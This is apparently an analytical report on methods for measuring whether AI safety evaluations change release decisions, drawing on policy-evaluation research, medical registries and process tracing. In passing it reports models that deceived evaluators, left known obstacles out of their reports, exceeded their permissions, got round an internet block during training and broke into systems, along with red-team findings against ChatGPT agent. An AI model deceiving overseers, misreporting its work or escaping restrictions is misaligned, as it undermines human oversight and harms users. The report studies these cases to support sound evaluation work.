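In the 1970s American researchers worried that the government was paying for evaluations of social programmes and then ignoring them. Carol Weiss, a sociologist, thought they were looking for the wrong kind of effect, because a single study rarely settles a decision. She argued that a study's ideas spread slowly among officials and change what they regard as a problem or a reasonable solution, often after everyone has forgotten where the ideas came from. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), based on interviews with 155 people in mental health agencies, she added that many officials couldn't point to a moment of decision because policy had built up from small steps.

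The second half of her argument fits the Pentagon very well. Its purchases grew batch by batch to 4,100 missiles before testing was complete, without anyone deciding to buy that many. The first half fits the planning officers who used environmental reports to set conditions, and perhaps OpenAI, which changed its launch rules after the GPT-4o episode. The lead analysis doesn't fit, because it changed a particular decision fairly quickly.

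Gradual influence is also hard to disprove as an explanation, because someone can always claim that a report with no visible effect changed the climate of opinion. And gradual influence can change ideas for the worse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol came to accept seal damage over years of flights, as each safe return made the next warning less alarming. AI developers could similarly come to accept worrying evaluation results if they release one model after another without a disaster.

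For *In Search of Impact* (1977), Michael Quinn Patton and colleagues randomly selected 20 of 170 federal health evaluations. For each one, they tried to interview an official who might have used it, the government's project officer and the evaluator. Of those who answered, 78% of the officials and 90% of the evaluators said the evaluation had affected the programme. None described new findings that had led directly to a major decision. The officials mostly said the evaluation had made them a little more certain of something they already partly knew.

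Wood and Jones found something similar 20 years later in a different country. In both studies most people reported some influence, and almost nobody reported a reversal. The evaluators also saw evaluations as more influential than the officials did, so an outside testing organisation may overstate its own effect on a launch.

Patton and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal whether a particular person cared about the evaluation and wanted the answer. Krings and his congressional correspondent played this role for the Sergeant York, and DeMuth did for the lead rule. But those evaluations succeeded, and it is easy to find such a person in hindsight. The Thiokol engineers also cared intensely, but they lost the argument. Caring seems to help more when the same person also controls the funding or has to approve the decision.

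Organisations may also run tests to justify their decisions. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations gather information they don't use, ask for more, and collect some of it after making the decision it was supposed to inform. They argued that this makes sense because people expect competent managers to consult evidence, so gathering it shows that a decision was made properly. Having gathered a lot of information also protects a manager whose decision goes wrong.

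The FDA's use of advisory committees gives some support to this view. Daval and colleagues say that the agency publicly cites favourable committee votes to strengthen its credibility, as it did when it authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for children. The literature review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* concludes from their study that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although its committee had voted almost unanimously against it, and the decision damaged the agency's reputation.

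The aducanumab affair also shows that seeking outside advice to signal competence can create difficulties for the organisation that does it. A committee impresses the public only if it can say no, and once it has said no in public, the agency has to explain itself. Similarly, if an AI developer invites an outside evaluator mainly to look responsible and the evaluator finds a problem, the developer will find the result awkward to ignore after advertising the evaluation. A test that begins as a display of competence may therefore still change a decision. Feldman and March's account is most convincing when an organisation can choose not to seek advice or can keep the answer private. The fall in the number of FDA committee meetings is at least consistent with the agency having learned to avoid seeking advice in some cases.

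### Where the comparison with AI fails

Weapons take much longer to build than AI models. In 1994 the Air Force expected to decide on early production of its F-22 fighter in June 1998 and to finish initial operational testing in November 2001, by which time it would have approved 80 aircraft. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released its successor within two months. The shorter cycle gives outside evaluators days to test a model, rather than the months that weapons testers have. It also allows a result that comes too late for one model to affect the next almost at once, whereas the Army waited years for a replacement for the Sergeant York.

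AI systems can also be easier to repair than aircraft. The Navy had to give the T-45A new wings, while a developer that hosts its own model can change a filter overnight for every customer. Releasing first and correcting later is therefore more reasonable for a chatbot than for an aircraft. Open-weight models lack this advantage, and quick repairs don't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices the fault.

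Weapons and drugs also have firmer standards. The Pentagon writes down the minimum performance it will accept from a weapon, and a drug trial normally states in advance what outcome it will measure. Outsiders can therefore see when a product has failed, even if the buyer goes ahead. No published standard of this kind existed for the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But such standards don't prevent a buyer from overruling a test, since the Army trucks went into full production after a clear failure.

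The largest difference between these cases and AI is who decides. The FDA can refuse a drug, a planning authority can refuse a power station, and Congress could stop paying for the Sergeant York. None of them profits from selling the product. The Pentagon, as the buyer, would also have suffered in battle if the gun didn't work. An AI developer usually tests its own model, judges the result and earns the revenue, although some laws now impose duties on it. If tests changed few decisions even when the decision-maker could refuse and had some reason to, an AI developer's claim that a result changed its plans needs specific evidence, such as a launch date or a draft decision from before the test.

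## How to measure the contribution, and where it is easier or harder

The most direct way to find out whether a test changed a decision is to write down the intended decision before anyone sees the result, then compare it with the decision made afterwards. Doctors have done this for tens of thousands of medical scans. AI developers don't publish records like these, so anyone studying a past release has to work from dates, documents and testimony, or look for patterns across many releases.

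### Recording the plan before the result

A medical scan can be sharp and accurate and still make no difference to the patient. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury arranged the possible benefits of imaging in six levels. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but doesn't guarantee it. The last column of the table suggests an equivalent of each level for AI evaluations.

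| Level | Medical scan | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The images are technically good | The test runs properly and the model has the tools it needs |
| 2 | Doctors can diagnose accurately from the images | The test catches dangerous models and clears safe ones |
| 3 | The result changes what the doctor thinks is wrong | The result changes what executives believe about the danger |
| 4 | The doctor changes the plan for treatment | The company changes the plan for release |
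| 5 | The patient does better | People suffer less harm or gain more benefit |
| 6 | The benefit to society is worth the cost | The benefit to society is worth the cost |

System cards mostly contain evidence about the first two levels, whereas counterfactual contribution belongs to level 4. Fryback and Thornbury's scheme fits companies less well than doctors in one respect, because it assumes that a doctor's thinking must change before the plan does. A company might delay a launch because of an alarm that its own executives think is false, if customers or legislators believe it.

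American cancer care produced an unusually large study of level 4. PET scans can reveal tumours by their chemical activity, and Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, agreed to pay for them in more kinds of cancer if clinics sent data to a new national registry. Before and after each scan, the patient's doctor filled in a questionnaire about the care they intended to give.

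In *Impact of positron emission tomography/computed tomography and positron emission tomography (PET) alone*, Hillner, Siegel and colleagues (2008) analysed the first year's 22,975 scans, from 1,178 centres. Doctors switched between treating and not treating the patient after 36.5% of scans (95% confidence interval 35.9% to 37.2%). Patients avoided a planned biopsy about 70% of the time.

That headline figure depends on what counts as a plan. Many doctors had written that without PET they would order some other scan. They had not yet chosen a treatment, so if they went on to treat the patient, the registry recorded it as a change. *Relationship Between Cancer Type and Impact of PET and PET/CT* (Hillner, Siegel and colleagues, 2008) covered 40,863 scans over two years. Other imaging had been the plan in 47.3% of cases, and doctors changed their plans after 38.0% of all scans. If we assume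 that PET added nothing in the cases where another scan was the plan, the 38.0% falls to 14.7%.

This assumption can even reverse a ranking. Doctors changed their plans after 48.7% of scans for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, the highest rate for any cancer listed. But they had planned other imaging for more of these patients than for any other group, and the adjusted figure for myeloma was 11.5%, the second lowest. Similarly, a developer whose recorded plan was always "test further, then decide" would appear to change its plan after almost every evaluation.

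How often a test changes decisions also depends on the setting. *Prognostic relevance of [18F]FDG PET/CT in triple-negative breast cancer* reports that patient management changed after 20.8% of scans overall, but after 8.6% of scans at the start of care and 34.9% in advanced disease. A single figure for how often evaluations change AI releases would probably hide differences at least as large, for example between minor updates and new flagship models.

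Doctors don't always do what they say they will, so researchers checked the plans stated in the registry against the bills that Medicare later received. *Intended versus inferred care after PET performed for initial staging* (2013) describes the rate of confirmation as "widely variable" but still judges intended care a reasonable measure. An AI company's stated plan would be easier to check in one way, because outsiders can see who gets access to a model and when.

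A changed plan may also fail to improve patients' outcomes. The PET scans moved more patients into treatment (28.3%) than out of it (8.2%), and extra treatment helps only if the scan was right and the treatment works. *PET/CT in Oncology* notes that the registry did not address how the changes affected patients. Levine and Julian (2008), in *Registries That Show Efficacy*, called such registries "good, but not good enough". Medicare's advisers concluded that the evidence linking PET to better outcomes was still weak, according to The Gray Sheet's *MedCAC Says PET Data Is Too Weak To Remove Registry Requirement*.

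For AI, the step from level 4 to level 5 is at least as uncertain. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. If a company withholds a model from customers but keeps using it to build the next one, a before-and-after record will show that the test changed the decision, but many of the risks will remain.

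The method requires a definite plan, someone who records it honestly, and a time when the plan exists but the result doesn't. Such a time is hard to find in AI development, because executives have usually seen results from earlier versions. For example, a record made just before Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 would have listed the stronger safeguards as already planned, and would have missed any contribution to that plan from the earlier results for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

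The other difficulty is that a company that wants to look responsive can write down a reckless plan it never meant to carry out, then "change" it. Doctors had less reason to misstate their plans, though any who wanted Medicare to keep paying for PET had some reason to report that the scans mattered.

### Tracing a single past decision

When nobody recorded the plan, researchers can use process tracing. They take two or more explanations of a decision, work out what each would lead them to find in the dates, documents and testimony, and then look. How much they learn depends on the kind of evidence:

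| Test | If the evidence is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation is slightly more likely | It is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The explanation remains possible | It is ruled out |
| Smoking gun | The explanation has strong support | It is somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | The explanation is confirmed and its rivals are ruled out | It is ruled out |

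For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results on staying within its permissions and reporting its work. If the results had been good, OpenAI might have released the model in October or soon afterwards, or it might still have withheld it because of the summer's incidents and the political pressure that followed.

To be true, the first explanation must pass two hoop tests. OpenAI must have intended to release the model, and the bad results must have come before the decision to shelve it. Both seem to hold. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

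The rival explanation has several versions, and some fail. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that got round a block on internet access during training on 20 September, according to a statement from OpenAI reported by Mint. Nor had OpenAI stopped releasing new models altogether. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded its cheaper model to GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference. The conference took place the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding Astra.

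A narrower version is still possible, in which the executives had become unwilling to take risks with their most capable model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists incidents that gave them reason to be cautious, including a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system and more than 50 cases of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, but that request was about training, so it doesn't directly explain a cancelled release.

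**Weak evidence ("straws in the wind").** On 3 September OpenAI had already cited GPT-6 Astra's ability to stay within its authorised scope as an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, so it didn't invent this criterion to justify a decision it had made for other reasons. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company also planned to investigate why this ability had declined in GPT-6.1 Astra. That fits the first explanation, but any company that sells agents would want to fix such a fault. The public statement by OpenAI's head of safety systems is also weak evidence, since a company would probably cite a safety test whichever explanation was true.

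There is weak evidence in the other direction. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although according to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Some decline in honest reporting was evidently not enough to stop the release.

Stronger evidence would be a smoking gun, such as a message from before 20 September in which someone with authority stopped the launch because of the test scores. A message that early would rule out the training incident and the pause that followed as the trigger. No such message is public, and neither are the dates of the tests. Doubly decisive evidence would require more, such as a pass mark written before the tests together with proof that everyone else had approved the launch. BetterEvaluation, a website for professional evaluators, warns that evidence this strong is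 rarely available.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which sounds close to one of the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could usefully publish how the withheld model and the released one compare on this test, without releasing its internal records. If the withheld model did much worse, the first explanation would become more likely. If the two scored about the same, that explanation would be doubtful.

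Andrew Bennett, writing in the newsletter *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), notes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. The calculation itself is short:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under the first explanation / its probability under the rival)

The probabilities below are guesses to show how this works.

| Evidence | If the result was decisive | If OpenAI would have withheld the model anyway | Ratio |
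|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| It had already measured the same behaviour | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Its head of safety systems cited the result | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| It later released GPT-6.2 Astra despite weaker reporting | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

The ratios multiply to about 2.3. Someone who started with even odds that the result was decisive would now put the probability at 0.70, and someone who started at one in four would put it at 0.43, so the public evidence leaves much of their disagreement unresolved. Now suppose the early, dated message turned up, and that its probability was 0.30 under the first explanation and 0.01 under the rival. That ratio of 30 would move both people above 0.95, a larger shift than all the press coverage produced.

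Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, and news reports that all rely on the same Wall Street Journal article are not. The two explanations must also be mutually exclusive, which they are here because I've defined them by what OpenAI would have done without the result. Looser versions, such as "the test mattered" and "the incidents mattered", could both be true. Collier (2019), in *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article*, credits later work with identifying three other ways rival explanations can be related besides ruling each other out. A researcher who treats overlapping causes as mutually exclusive will credit only one, which is a mistake when each cause was enough on its own to produce the decision.

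### Checking each link in the chain

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, proposed contribution analysis in *Addressing Attribution Through Contribution Analysis* (2001) as a method for evaluating public programmes that have no comparison group. The evaluator sets out the steps by which the programme is supposed to produce its effect, the assumptions behind each step, and other influences that might explain the effect. They then collect existing evidence, write up the case, look for more evidence where the case is weakest, and revise it. The finished account should persuade a reasonable sceptic, but it does not amount to proof.

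Apollo Research's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 shows why the method is useful. The warning might have contributed through five steps: (1) Apollo received a version with the faults that customers would otherwise have met, (2) it found those faults, (3) it told Anthropic, (4) the warning affected what Anthropic did in training, and (5) the new training removed the faults. Anthropic's system card supports the first three steps fairly well. The evidence for the fourth is weak because Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour themselves, and the evidence for the fifth is weak because the card reports no second round of Apollo's tests. A researcher should therefore ask when Apollo gave its warning and when Anthropic decided to retrain, because Apollo can't have prompted the decision if the decision came first.

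Long chains are also less probable than they seem. If each of the five links has a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of only 0.33. Readers tend to miss this in a written account because each step seems plausible as they reach it.

Contribution analysis doesn't produce a number, and it is easy to abuse. An evaluator seeking funds can write a persuasive story about its own influence and mention other possible causes only briefly. A partial remedy is to have someone else use the same documents to make the strongest case that the evaluation made no difference.

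### Comparing many releases

A study of many releases could measure the contribution of evaluations without relying on anyone's account of a single release. For example, a framework might require a delay whenever a model scores 50 or more on a hacking test. A model that scores 51 is barely more dangerous than one that scores 49, so if the company delays most models just above the threshold and few just below it, the score probably caused the difference.

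This design needs a fixed numerical threshold, many models close to it and scores that nobody can adjust. AI releases don't reliably meet any of these conditions. If staff lower a score from 51 to 49 whenever a launch is commercially important, the models just below the threshold will include the ones the company most wanted to release, so they will no longer be comparable to the models just above it. An unusually large number of scores just below the threshold would be a sign of this.

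Comparing models that had outside testing with models that didn't is easier to arrange but can be badly misleading. In an invented example of 100 releases, 40 are of worrying models and 60 are of ordinary ones. The developers delay half of the worrying models and a tenth of the ordinary ones, regardless of what outside evaluators find. They send 30 of the worrying models and 10 of the ordinary ones for outside testing. As a result, 16 of the 40 tested models are delayed (40%), compared with 10 of the 60 untested ones (17%). Outside testing has no effect in this example, but it seems to more than double the rate of delay.

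Assigning tests at random would solve that problem. Developers are unlikely to let chance decide whether they test a flagship model, but they could choose at random which of their many small updates get an extra week of testing. The results would apply only to minor releases. Researchers could also give executives invented test reports with randomly varied results and ask what they would do, much as the South African tuberculosis study did with clinicians, although this would show only what executives say they would do.

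There may also be too few releases. The number needed to estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If test results change one release in ten, estimating that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 138 releases (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* drew on 75 public system cards. With 75 releases, the margin is almost seven points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. To compare releases with and without outside testing, a researcher would need nearly 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that outside testing raises the share of changed releases from 10% to 20%.

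Even these figures assume that the releases are independent, which they aren't. The same executives at a company make successive decisions under the same policy, often about models built on the same base. If each company contributes ten releases and the correlation between decisions at the same company is 0.2, the required number of releases is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so 138 becomes about 390. By the time that many frontier models exist, the tests and policies will have changed so much that the average may not describe any of them.

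### Which kinds of influence are easiest to trace

An evaluation's contribution is easiest to measure when a tester reports a specific flaw and the developer fixes it before launch. The report has a date, other people can reproduce the flaw, the fix is identifiable, and a second test shows whether it worked.

Work by the British and American institutes on ChatGPT agent comes close to this. In July 2025 OpenAI launched the product, which can operate a computer for its user, and that September it described the testing in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI, the American institute, found two previously unknown security flaws. Its attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. In May, the British institute began testing the safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed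 reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and some of these led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or further training of its classifiers.

These repairs are good evidence that the institutes had influence, but weaker evidence that they influenced a release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent but attacked the released version, so its findings improved a product that was already on sale. The British work started two months before the launch, and some of it could have affected the version released, but OpenAI's summary doesn't separate the reports by date or product. OpenAI might also have found some of the flaws later by itself, in which case the institutes' contribution was to shorten the time users were exposed to those flaws.

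Testers' reports on one model can lead to fixes that protect later models for years, even after people forget where the fixes came from. For example, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods. A study that looks only at the release the testers evaluated will therefore undercount what their reports contributed.

Feedback during training is harder to trace. The developer may change the training data or the rewards many times in response to test scores, and for most of training there is no release plan to compare with. The best evidence would be a dated entry in the engineering records that links a change to a particular test result. Training a second copy of the model without the change would show what the change did, but that is rarely affordable for a large model, and small models may respond differently to the same change.

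It is also harder to measure how much each result contributed when a committee weighs them together. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had conflicting results from its own staff and from outside evaluators, and no executive could easily say how much each one counted. Before discussing the evidence, each member of an advisory group could write down what they would recommend if one item were missing. Their answers would be guesses, but they would at least be recorded before the group agreed on a shared explanation.

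Clean results that permit a release leave even less evidence of their influence, because the launch goes ahead on time. Unless somebody recorded that the company would have waited without them, the release looks the same as one where nobody cared about the test. The GPT-4o update is an exception only because it failed in public and OpenAI then explained its decision to release it.

An evaluation's influence is hardest to measure when developers act before it takes place. If engineers know that an outside team will arrive in June, they may repair a weak filter in May. The team then reports that the filter works, and the company releases the model as planned, so a record of its plans before and after the test shows no change. Anthropic found a fourth break-in by its models while preparing material for METR, but outsiders know this only because the company disclosed it.

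A developer could measure this effect by dividing its safeguards into two groups at random, telling its engineers that outsiders will test the first group in a month, and comparing how many faults the engineers fix in each group before the testers arrive. The engineers might neglect the second group, so the developer would also have to check those safeguards before launch.

### A record that developers could keep

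Most of these problems would be smaller if developers wrote down what they intended. A useful record could fit on a page. Here is one for Heron, the invented model that was due for launch on 1 June:

| Entry | Date | What the company writes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended decision | 1 May | Launch on 1 June with the existing filter; hacking functions for vetted customers only |
| Result that would change it | 1 May | Delay if testers get past the filter in more than 5 of 100 attempts |
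| Result | 20 May | Testers got past the filter in 60 of 100 attempts |
| Decision | 22 May | Repair the filter and launch on 22 June; no change to who gets the hacking functions |
| Reasons | 22 May | The filter result; no recent incident or government request affected the date |

With this page, an outsider could see at once that the test led to the repair and the delay but not to the restriction.

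The second entry is the most demanding because the company must say what would change its decision. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly aims to define in advance which results on its own tests would put a model above a capability threshold. A company could still depart from its stated rule when a result is ambiguous or a test turns out to be faulty, provided it recorded why. It should also record the decisions in which nothing changed, since the public record omits most of them.

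A developer should write the first entry well before a public launch. METR argues for testing dangerous capabilities earlier and forecasting them before training. A developer that followed this advice would write one entry before training, another before staff could use the model and a third before release. Each would record what the company believed at that stage, so the effect of early results would still be visible after they had shaped the plan for the next stage.

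Someone outside the company needs to hold the plan, or the company could rewrite it afterwards. To protect trade secrets before launch, the company can first send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the plan that would no longer match if anyone altered a word, and hand over the plan itself later. A matching fingerprint proves that the plan existed when the company sent the fingerprint, but not that the company meant to follow it. A holder with more access, such as an auditor or an embedded evaluator, could compare the plan with advertising contracts, computing reservations and messages to customers, which are hard to fake.

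The holder could publish totals without revealing individual files. For example, it might report that in one year developers filed 60 plans, changed 9 after a test and went ahead against their own stated rule in 4 cases. Those totals would be better evidence of testing's influence than any collection of announced delays.

Companies have few reasons to record their release plans voluntarily. Their lawyers would warn that if a company broke its own written rule by launching a system, anyone suing over the resulting harm could use the rule as evidence. Executives might respond by writing vague plans or by settling the real plan in conversation. The PET registry collected records of nearly 23,000 scans in its first year because Medicare wouldn't pay for scans without the forms. Governments that buy AI systems and insurers that cover them could also make records a condition of purchase or coverage,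 and a legislature could limit the use of those records in court if companies keep them complete.
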